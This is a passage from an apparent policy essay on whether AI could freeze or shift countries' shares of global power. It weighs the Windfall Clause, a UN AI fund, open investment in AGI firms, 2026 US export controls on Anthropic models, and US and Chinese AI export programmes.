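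Irrelevance would also weaken Beitz's argument, because it depends on cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls's followers and many of their critics agree that if Atlantis reappeared, nobody would owe its people distributive justice, because they had shared no institutions with the rest of the world. People shut out of the automated economy could end up in a similar position, losing their claim as partners when they most needed it.

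Other claims do not depend on cooperation. Pogge's tax partly compensates people for resources they might have used if others had not taken them, whether or not the two groups ever worked together. A state can also dominate people whose labour it does not need, perhaps more easily than before, since they can no longer threaten to stop working.

### Why permanence needs a stronger justification

People put up with many unfair arrangements because they hope to change them. A permanent ranking of states would remove that hope. It would also affect many more people than a temporary one, and nearly all of them would have had no part in the decision. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 6.5 billion people would be born under an arrangement that lasted 50 years, and 130 billion under one that lasted a thousand.

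The risk of making moral mistakes permanent is another reason for caution. Most of the governments negotiating a freeze in 1820 would have accepted slavery, serfdom or colonial rule, and few of the negotiators would have thought to consult colonized people. Today's governments probably have moral blind spots of their own, and a permanent settlement would give later generations no way to correct them.

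Permanence is not always objectionable, and hardly anyone would mind a permanent ban on slavery. A person who did not know where or to whom they would be born could accept that ban, since it would protect them in any case. They would have much less reason to accept a rule that permanently gave one country 25% of world power and another 0.01%.

Delaying a treaty can also have permanent effects. If the leading country claimed most of the solar system during a few years without one, the result would be as hard to reverse as a bad treaty. Governments that decide to wait therefore need as strong a justification as governments that decide to sign.

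### What could justify today's ranking

The way states reached their present ranks does little to justify those ranks. Pogge describes the present distribution of territory as tainted by conquest, genocide, colonialism and enslavement, though he sets the point aside for most of his argument. Past choices about saving and industry justify some of the differences between countries, but that justification weakens as the people who made those choices die.

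The frontier AI states could argue that they deserve more because their companies built the technology. Inventors do deserve a reward, but only for a limited time. Patents usually last 20 years, and few people think James Watt's descendants should still collect a fee on every engine.

Preserving present shares of power needs as much justification as equalising them, even though present shares are already in place. As Pogge argued in reply to Rawls, there is no natural or neutral way to arrange the world economy, so every set of rules favours some peoples over others.

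The best argument for holding states in their present places is that it may keep the peace. The great powers may reject any treaty that costs them their rank, and a war between them could be disastrous for everyone, including weaker states such as Malawi. The founders of the United Nations accepted a similar bargain in 1945, when they gave five states permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council to keep them in the organisation. Any amendment to the Charter needs the consent of all five, which is one reason Britain and France still have their seats long after losing their empires.

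The danger of war could justify large concessions to the great powers for as long as the danger lasts. It does not justify the exact shares of power that states hold in 2026, and it is a weak reason to make those shares permanent, because if AI could enforce a treaty forever, it could presumably also enforce an orderly revision of the treaty every few decades. The premise that today's ranking of states lacks a sufficient justification therefore seems sound.

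### Which arrangements the argument covers

The last premise is true of only some forms of share-preserving AI. A balance in which each nation's AI holds the others back could easily fail within decades. A treaty enforced by an AI could last far longer. The argument applies most clearly to a treaty with no end date and no way to amend it. A treaty that fixed shares for 20 years and then lapsed would be much less objectionable, provided that the leading states could not use those years to make themselves impossible to challenge.

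Shares might also stay fixed without any agreement, if fully automated economies all grew at the same rate. It is hard to say who would then have done wrong, because nobody would have decided on the result. Ronzoni suggests an answer in earlier work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She asks whether states, given their power over one another, ought to create global institutions of the kind that could make inequality unjust, rather than whether such institutions already exist. On that approach, governments that foresaw an unjust freeze and did nothing to prevent it could be at fault.

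### If every other outcome is worse

A defender of the freeze can accept the case so far and still say that a freeze would be better than any available alternative. If AI widens the gaps by default, fixed shares would protect poor countries from falling further behind. It would be odd to condemn an agreement that left Malawi better off than any other agreement it could get.

For the Malawian government, this is a good reason to sign. It is a much weaker excuse for the United States or China, because what is feasible depends largely on what they are willing to accept. Pogge makes this point with an imaginary speech in which rich countries, which would have to pay for the reform, tell the global poor that they care deeply about equality, but that it is unrealistic to expect rich countries to comply with fairer rules.

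Some obstacles are real, however. Pogge argues that countries could enforce his tax without a world government by putting duties on trade with any country that did not pay, but he concedes that the scheme would need the willing cooperation of most of the richer states. Even a well-meaning American president might fear that China would cheat, or that the treaty would not get the two-thirds majority it needs in the Senate. If such a president had offered everything possible, a freeze could be the best choice available. Malawians would still have a complaint against whoever made better choices impossible, and a good reason to insist on reopening the terms when circumstances changed.

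### Whether a larger share would only strengthen rulers

A larger national share of power might also not help ordinary people. A dictator could use it to strengthen the police or to build AI systems that made a revolt hopeless. If national power matters only because of its effect on individuals, as Pettit is willing to assume, giving more of it to an oppressive government could make things worse.

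*The Domination of States*, a philosophical critique of Pettit's position, argues that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even if the government does not represent them. The people lose some of their basic power to decide how to constitute their state. The paper rejects the idea that outsiders can make up for this by promoting individual freedom, because domination is a lasting relation of power, not a series of acts that a later benefit could offset. This is a strong reason not to let foreign powers control badly governed countries, but a weaker reason to give the rulers of those countries more resources, since their subjects already live under one unchecked power.

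The worry also applies to the leading states, because a freeze would preserve the power of whoever ruled them, however they had come to rule. The worry is weaker for a democracy such as Malawi, where voters removed sitting presidents in 2020 and 2025, than for a country where the ruler's family owns the oil.

Pogge would pay the money from his resource tax to governments that use it well. If rulers diverted it, the tax's administrators could work through UN agencies or charities, or spend the money in another country where it would do more good. Clear rules would give local elites a reason to behave better, since they too would lose if the payments stopped. Paying through agencies or charities could protect people's incomes from a bad government, but it could not give them a share of power, because a charity that hands out food or AI services still cannot vote in an international body or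 defend a border for them.

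## Proposals to share the money AI makes

Governments, companies and charities have proposed many ways to spread AI's gains to countries that might otherwise miss out. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what is shared. A donor can share the resources needed to develop AI, such as compute, data and skilled staff. It can share access to finished systems, for instance through lower prices or models that anyone can download. Or it can share the proceeds, such as part of a company's profits or a government's tax revenue.

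Dennis and colleagues also describe three motives for benefit sharing. Some supporters want faster economic growth in poor countries. Others want technological self-determination, so that a country can shape the AI it relies on. Frontier AI states may also have a geopolitical motive, since sharing can win them allies, customers and support for their safety rules. These motives can conflict. A gift that makes a country dependent on the donor may suit a donor that wants influence, but the recipient's government may have hoped to avoid that dependence.

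Money suits the first motive best. A recipient can spend it on chips, clinics or roads, so it may be more useful than AI services of the same value. But Clare, Manning and Dennis, three of the report's authors, write in a summary with the same title that money may do little for self-determination. Each financial proposal should therefore be judged on whether it would change national shares of power or only incomes.

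### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal is in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which suggests that an AI company voluntarily sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. The company would sign before it had much to lose by doing so. The contract would be with a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the common good.

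O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of world output. Their legal argument depends on such profits being very unlikely, as they seemed in 2020. Directors must act in their company's interest, and a promise to share a windfall can meet that duty because it will probably never cost the company anything and may earn the goodwill of staff, customers and governments. The argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, so companies have more reason to sign early than late.

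The payments work like income tax, with a higher rate on each additional slice of profit. In the report's illustrative version, a firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A firm always keeps more by earning more. The small early payments give everyone practice while little is at stake, and they make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

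In 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm above the 0.1% line. The chipmaker Nvidia has since crossed it, earning $65.3 billion in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual profits would be about 0.2% of world output, and under these brackets it would owe roughly $1.3 billion a year, or about 0.5% of those profits.

### A firm that earns 5% of world output

If an American AI company that had signed the clause made profits equal to 5% of world output, those profits would be $6.3 trillion a year on 2026 figures, more than Germany's entire output.

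| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | $126 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.14 trillion | $11 billion |
| 1% to 5% | 20% | $5.05 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| Total | | $6.3 trillion | $1.02 trillion |

The firm would give away about 16% of its profits, or 0.8% of world output. If the distributor split all of it equally among the 5.4 billion people of the Global South, each would get about $190 a year. That is a little over two weeks' income for the average person there, but nearly a third of Malawi's annual output per person.

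Rich countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, according to the OECD, and several large donors have cut their budgets since. Even if all of that aid had gone to the Global South, it would have been only $39 per person, so one company's payment would be almost five times as large. Governments could also raise much more without a new institution by taxing AI profits and enlarging their aid budgets. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded this target in 2023. If the United States alone met it, American aid would be about $227 billion a year, more than all official aid in 2024.

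The payment would do much less for the Global South's relative position, raising its share of world income from about 18% to just under 19%. Holding that share steady would take about 16 times as much money in Latham-Proença's scenario of a ten-year lag.

The company would still have $5.3 trillion. If the United States taxed this at its current corporate rate of 21%, the Treasury would collect $1.1 trillion, slightly more than the Global South would receive. The rest would belong to the shareholders, who could reinvest it.

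Money can turn into power if the recipient saves it. If the Global South invested every dollar for ten years at a 5% return, it would own about $13 trillion in assets, roughly 3% of Davidson's estimate of the world's productive capital today. But many recipients would need the money for food and medicine, and the company's owners could save far more over the same ten years. The clause would slow the growth of the gap between the owners and the Global South but not close it.

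Recipient countries would also have little control over the payments. They would not be parties to the contract, so if the firm stopped paying, the distributor would have to sue, probably in an American court. O'Keefe and colleagues want everyone to have some voice in how the distributor spends the money, and suggest electing some of its managers or letting individuals challenge them in court.

The proposals leave open how to divide the money between countries. If the 193 members of the UN each got an equal share of the $1.02 trillion, a country of ten thousand people would receive about $530,000 per person, and India would receive less than $4 per person. An equal payment to every person on Earth, including Americans, would be about $120.

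### From a clause to a trust

The nearest thing to a working Windfall Clause was OpenAI's structure. It limited investors' returns, to 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the limit was to go to a non-profit organisation. Early in 2025 Dennis and colleagues reported that OpenAI planned to drop this model to attract investors, and that no other company in the AI supply chain had to distribute profits above a threshold. OpenAI made the change that October, and the non-profit now holds ordinary shares. No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause since.

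A separate group of researchers proposed the Windfall Trust to address who would receive the money. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, describes it as a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth. In a talk called *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, proposed paying the poorest people first, so that a minimum income would rise steadily as the fund grew. She has since argued for a global dividend system in *The Missing Institution*.

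The Trust now works mainly on research and policy. OpenAI's list of policy projects, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, names it as the organiser of national working groups on AI economics. Other versions of the idea have also become more national. According to Futurism, the "public wealth fund" that OpenAI proposed in 2026 would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth. This would leave out people in other countries. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists windfall mechanisms among proposals worth studying and testing. If frontier AI states alone set up such funds, their citizens would be better off, but the ranking of countries would stay the same.

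Critics have also objected to the clause's timing. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. Under its brackets, a firm whose profits had just reached 1% of world output, about $1.3 trillion, would owe only $11 billion. By the time the firm owed a large sum, it might be powerful enough to resist paying.

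*The Intelligence Dividend*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would finance a permanent fund from two sources and pay every person the same dividend. Data centres would immediately start paying a small charge on their electricity, whichever company's models they ran. Companies would also sign a windfall clause, committing them to pay in a share of their profits once those profits passed 0.25% of world output. The share would rise to 25% of any profits above 1% of world output. A firm whose profits equalled 5% of world output would then owe at least 1% of world output, about a quarter more than under the 2020 brackets.

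A permanent fund is better than yearly gifts because its capital would keep earning returns even if the companies stopped paying. But if individuals received all the returns and governments had no say over the capital, the fund would raise poor countries' incomes much more than their power.

### A United Nations fund

The UN has proposed a far smaller fund with a different purpose. In September 2024 its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", and governments asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for financing options. In response, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

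The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. Countries at the bottom have weak internet connections, unreliable electricity and very few experts. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would help a group of these countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has some basic compute in its universities or government offices and a small number of AI professionals, and is testing AI in fields such as health and farming. It can also take part effectively in international talks about AI.

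Donors, UN bodies, representatives of the recipients and other groups would run the fund through a steering committee, and independent panels would assess technical merit. Grants could depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The fund would have clear goals and close after meeting them.

All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and charities would provide most of the money, and the UN suggests several further sources:

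- Technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one.
- Donor governments could make binding pledges for many years ahead, and the fund could sell bonds against them to get the money early. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, has raised money this way.
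- Creditors could cancel part of a poor country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI.

Small charges can take a long time to add up. In the UN's own example, Unitaid, a global health agency, took almost two decades to raise more than $2.5 billion through a charge on airline tickets.

In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). Five months later in Shanghai, he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes an appeal for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity at a November summit on AI safety in Barbados, which he attended, but mentions no pledges to the fund. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves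 office at the end of December.

Promises of money for AI in poor countries are common. An African summit resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund. But the UN warns that several of these announcements don't say clearly where the money will come from, and that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from them.

The fund's $3 billion comes to 56 cents for each person in the Global South. If the fund spent it all on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000, about 0.6% of the world's AI compute by Stanford HAI's count, with nothing left for electricity or staff. At the Barbados summit, Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A fund of this size could do little to redirect that transfer.

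The fund would at least spend its money on the right things. Imam and Temple's work suggests that the poorest countries have more trouble using technology well than acquiring it, and trained officials and engineers would help them use it. These people would also stay useful after the grants ended. A country gains a little power when it can judge a foreign supplier's offer or send a competent negotiator to a conference. But the fund aims to raise the lowest countries by one tier out of five, so even if it succeeded, they would still be several tiers below the leaders.

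### Buying a share of the company

Poor countries might also own part of the AI companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments anywhere be allowed to buy shares in whichever companies develop AGI. He describes this as close to the present arrangement, with some improvements. The host country, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Even the host country's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

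Bostrom's reasons are mostly practical. Property law is old and well tested, unlike a world body set up in a hurry. Powerful people in many countries would own shares and so have a reason to defend the arrangement. A rival state that owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to race against it.

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership is very unequal worldwide, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But if the United States nationalised AGI and divided it equally among its citizens, about 96% of humanity would have nothing, and the coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence under his model, but asks which realistic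 alternative would give them more. He adds that charities or governments could buy shares on their behalf.

This is a good argument against nationalisation, but open investment would still tend to preserve the current distribution of wealth among countries. Suppose people in every country spent 1% of a year's output on shares in a new AGI company. Americans would put in $324 billion and own 26% of the shares, while people in sub-Saharan Africa would put in about $25 billion and own 2%. If the shares then rose a hundredfold, the American stake would be worth $32 trillion and the African one $2.5 trillion. Africans would have gained about $2,000 each, a very large sum in most of the region, but the two groups' shares of the company would be unchanged.

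Real investors in poor countries would do worse than in this example, because people with low incomes have less to spare. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that people who have little savings during the transition to AGI could be unable to support themselves if AGI then took their jobs. Such people could not have bought many shares. Latecomers also pay a price that already reflects the profits other investors expect, so much of the gain goes to earlier shareholders. A Malawian who buys shares in a famous AI company in 2027 gets rich only if AI earns far more than the market expected.

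Someone would have to give shares to poor countries, or sell them cheaply, to change the pattern of ownership. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version of the Windfall Clause that does this. A company whose profits passed the threshold would issue new shares to a non-profit organisation, slightly reducing the fraction owned by existing shareholders. Dennis and colleagues describe an international AI Growth Bond, in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world. The dividends would rise if AI companies did very well, which is when people who had lost their jobs would need them most.

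If machines do most of the world's work, a lasting claim on their earnings, such as stock, is worth more than a yearly grant. It also adds more to a country's flexible influence, if the country can sell the stock and use the money for something else. A large enough gift of stock could therefore change countries' shares of the world's wealth, and some of that wealth could later become power.

### Income without votes

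People can own part of a company without always having a say in what it does. Bostrom's sketch has three classes of shares. All receive profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares. The other two classes could be reserved for citizens of countries that had accepted certain rules for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. The numbers are illustrative, and Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But if a company had 900 Class A shares and a single Class C share, the Class A owners would receive 99.9% of the profits and the Class C owner could still outvote them.

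Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, chose a structure with a similar effect when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. One special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, and their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

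If a group of African governments bought a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares, they would receive a tenth of any dividends paid on those shares. If ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9% of the vote in proportion to their holdings, the governments would have about 5%. Even if they bought every ordinary share, they could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board. They could not make the company build a data centre in Nairobi or keep serving a country that had quarrelled with Washington.

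The founders are in the reverse position, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the special share's vote. If they gave all of that equity to people in the Global South, a great deal of income might move to poor countries, but control of the company would not change. The structure may serve a good purpose, since it could stop investors from pushing the company to take risks for profit. But it would also shut out foreign governments whose interests the company affected. Non-voting shares reserved for countries outside a joint AI project would have the same weakness.

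Shareholders with votes would still depend on the country where the company was based. Under Bostrom's model, the American government could stop the company from selling a product, shut down its work on more advanced models or restrict exports on national security grounds. It could also break its promise to respect foreign owners. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The invasion of Ukraine gave them a strong reason, but other governments could see that wealth held in another country is safe only while relations are good.

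As insurance against the United States going back on its word, Bostrom suggests that the company could put many of its data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort. Several parties might also share the means to disable important AI hardware remotely. These measures would give other governments some real control through their hold over the machines, even if they owned no shares.

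## Proposals to share access to AI and the means to build it

Instead of a share of AI's profits, a country could receive the technology itself, either as access to a finished model or as the means to build one. A hospital in Nairobi that reads X-rays with an American model is only a user, and if the supplier raises its price or drops the hospital as a customer, the hospital must pay more or look elsewhere. Wider access of this kind would not necessarily give more countries the ability to build models. To build one of similar quality, Kenya would need many chips, a large supply of electricity, data, experienced engineers and the money to build a new model every year or so, because models soon become outdated. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few countries dominate both access to AI and participation in its development.

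### What a country can receive, and who can take it back

The second row of the table refers to a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

| What the country receives | Who can withdraw it | What the country keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | The developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, and their governments | Finished work, and experience of using AI |
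| A model's published weights | Nobody, once the country has a copy | The model, which slowly becomes outdated |
| Computing time in a foreign data centre | The centre's owner and the governments with power over it | Anything saved elsewhere |
| Chips on its own territory | Nobody can easily remove them, but the exporting country can refuse to replace them | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete |
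| Training for its people, and data | Nobody, though trained people can emigrate | Skills and data |

Access through a developer's servers is the easiest kind to give because the recipient needs little more than an internet connection. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens a user sends (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and $40 per million the model writes. A civil servant who sent it 100,000 tokens of documents each working day and got 10,000 back would cost about $300 a year, half of Malawi's annual output per person. A donor with $1 billion a year could pay for 3.3 million civil servants to use the model this much. They might collect more tax or run better clinics, which would make their country somewhat stronger. But the donor could stop paying at any time, and the country would have learned little about how to make a model.

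Published weights give a country more independence. It can adapt the model to a local language and keep its citizens' data within its borders, and no foreign company can see its questions or cut off its access. It still needs computers to run the model, and it depends on the developer to publish the next one. Weights alone do not reveal the data and methods that produced them, so a country could use a published model for years without being able to train a rival.

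A country with its own compute can train models as well as run them, but it depends on whoever sells the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an American rule published in November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta with these chips more easily than an Indonesian company. Such data centres could raise the share of the world's compute located in Indonesia, but Americans would own the machines.

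The rule also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from listed countries. The list includes China, but has also long included very poor countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Training and data take longer to produce benefits. A government that records its people speaking their own languages can build a better speech system than a foreign company would bother to make. If the government publishes the recordings, foreign companies can use them too, so it gains a useful tool but no bargaining power.

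### How the United States restricted access in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations.

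Anthropic then planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). After several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic went beyond its original plan. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) describes an extension to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries.

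Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats the Financial Times' list of 14 of the 15 countries. Eight are European, and India is the only one in the Global South. Anthropic picked organisations whose software would do the most damage if attackers broke into it, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it favours countries that already make the world's software.

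On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed both under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

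The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied with the order but considered it a misunderstanding. Its tests showed that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same flaws.

American organisations were the first to regain access to the more powerful version, Mythos 5. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a group of them, more than 100 according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that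 Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and address them. It also promised American officials early access to its most advanced models.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The damage abroad was probably small, because the interruption was short and customers could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime. But no foreign government appears to have had a part in the decisions to end and restore access. The United States showed that it could cut off customers around the world from a leading model within days of its release.

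### The permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that restrictions like these could leave most countries behind for good. He gives three reasons for American companies and officials to favour customers at home. Foreign rivals can use an American model's answers to train their own models, criminals can misuse the American model, and there may not be enough compute to serve everyone.

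Frontier AI would still harm countries that lacked it. Their exporters would compete with foreign firms that used better AI, and their banks would face criminals who used it. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht says that by default most countries would bear all the risks and get very few of the benefits.

He calls the result a periphery because people there would grow steadily richer by today's standards, but their exports, such as Japanese machines or Milanese suits, would be worth an ever smaller share of the world economy, and their governments would have little say over anything important. This resembles what happens to the Global South in Latham-Proença's scenario of a ten-year lag. Leicht, however, is thinking mainly of middle powers, countries such as France and Japan that have advanced economies but no leading AI developer.

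He thinks countries are most likely to end up on the periphery by attempting self-sufficiency. If a government makes its companies buy inferior domestic AI, their products become less competitive, and it then has to protect those products as well. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Ageing middle powers would be trying to rejoin a world economy that was growing faster than they were.

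Leicht's evidence for the cost of short delays is weaker. He writes that by late May a few American companies had a two-month head start with Mythos, and that the effects of a permanent lag of this length could quickly compound. Latham-Proença's central scenario suggests that slow adoption is a far greater danger than late release. In that scenario, a permanent two-month lag would never cost a country more than 3% of its income, whereas a ten-year lag would cost it 80%.

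But a short lag could matter much more where AI systems compete directly. A two-month-old model can translate a letter as well as it ever did, but a bank that relies on it for defense might lose to an attacker using the newest model. Leicht's worry is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks, financial trading and war.

### Trading electricity for access

Leicht advises other countries to bargain for access to American AI. American developers are short of sites for data centres and of power to run them, so another country could supply land, electricity, money or political support in return for guaranteed access to the models that its data centres run. He thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose compute that its companies had already paid for. Countries with other leverage, such as American military bases or important exports, might not need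 to build anything.

The guarantee seems weaker than he suggests. If Washington cut off the model, the data centre would keep running until the host country retaliated by switching off the power. Retaliating would cost the host its rent and scare away other investors, so it might well hesitate. The threat to switch off the power would also weaken as the chips aged, unless the company kept renewing them. And if 20 countries made the same bargain, the company could move its work to the other 19. A company's promise alone would be even weaker, since Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 through a government order that the company opposed.

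Suppose the country starts with 1% of world output, and everyone else's output then grows tenfold. Without frontier AI, the country's output only doubles, and its share falls to 0.2%. If the deal holds, its output also grows tenfold, but a fifth of the gain goes to American suppliers in fees, so it ends with about 0.8% of world income. To end with more than 1%, it would have to use the same models better than others did, or save more of its income and buy productive assets.

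Leicht accepts much of this. He describes the drawback as deep technological dependence and even "geopolitical submission", and says that no economic position lasts. A country that becomes hard to replace, for example by making essential machinery or medicines, gets resources to invest in whatever matters next. This gives it flexible influence, which could eventually raise its share of power. A country that only rents out land and supplies electricity would have fewer resources to invest.

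Qatar may show how much a well-placed country can get. In November 2026 the United States agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At $30,000 each, even $20 billion would buy about 670,000 chips, which is nearly 4% of the world's compute by Stanford HAI's count. Qatar produces about 0.2% of world output. If it owned the chips, its share of compute would rise greatly, though it would need American permission to replace them. But Qatar was already rich and has abundant gas. Malawi, which does not have enough electricity for its own people, could not make the same offer.

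Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, reports that he also has a more ambitious plan, for allied middle powers to build their own frontier models together at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. This is in some tension with his warning against self-sufficiency, although a large alliance would have more talent and customers than one country. Paying the whole cost would take about half a percent of the European Union's output each year. The poorest countries in the Global South could not afford even a tenth of it.

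### The American offer

The United States now sells its AI abroad through a government programme. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the packages must exclude Chinese companies and technology. The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme, reports that the department received 78 applications.

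Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that by November the US government had chosen 33 groups for its AI export programme. The programme has been renamed American SI Exports because the government now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu". A chosen package gets faster export reviews and help finding federal finance. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with single deals that do not cover every layer of the AI stack.

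This could bring AI to a buyer sooner, and a shorter lag would protect its share of world output. But a government that bought everything from one menu would depend on the United States for its chips, its models and the security of both. It would also have no firm promise of support, because the International Trade Administration's (2026) call for proposals states that selection does not guarantee any particular form of federal assistance. In the same week that the Commerce Department named the 33 groups, it made faster reviews more valuable to buyers by publishing the rule requiring licences for chips going to Brazil and Indonesia.

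American critics Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue instead, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the programme should serve as economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right that it mostly approves such deals, it has so far changed little for countries that companies already considered unattractive customers. Using the programme as statecraft might extend it to more of these countries, but would also give the US government more reason to attach political conditions.

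### The Chinese offer

China's most useful contribution has come from its companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, have published the weights of many of their models, and anyone can download them without the Chinese government's permission. These models have usually been some months behind the best American ones. A ministry that kept a copy of one could continue using it after a dispute with China or the United States.

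A copy of an open Chinese model also makes dependence on an American supplier less dangerous. A country that uses the best American model every day and has the Chinese one ready would lose only the difference between the two if it were cut off. This protection would shrink if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, and Leicht thinks they are already moving away from open release. The country also needs chips to run the copy. The American rule on remote compute concerns companies from China and other listed countries, but American officials could use similar rules to limit what anyone runs on American chips abroad.

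The Chinese government has concentrated on training and diplomacy. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. That September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a capacity-building plan that included courses and seminars for those countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China presents the organisation as a way to give the Global South a larger voice, though how much larger would depend on who sets its agenda and controls its budget.

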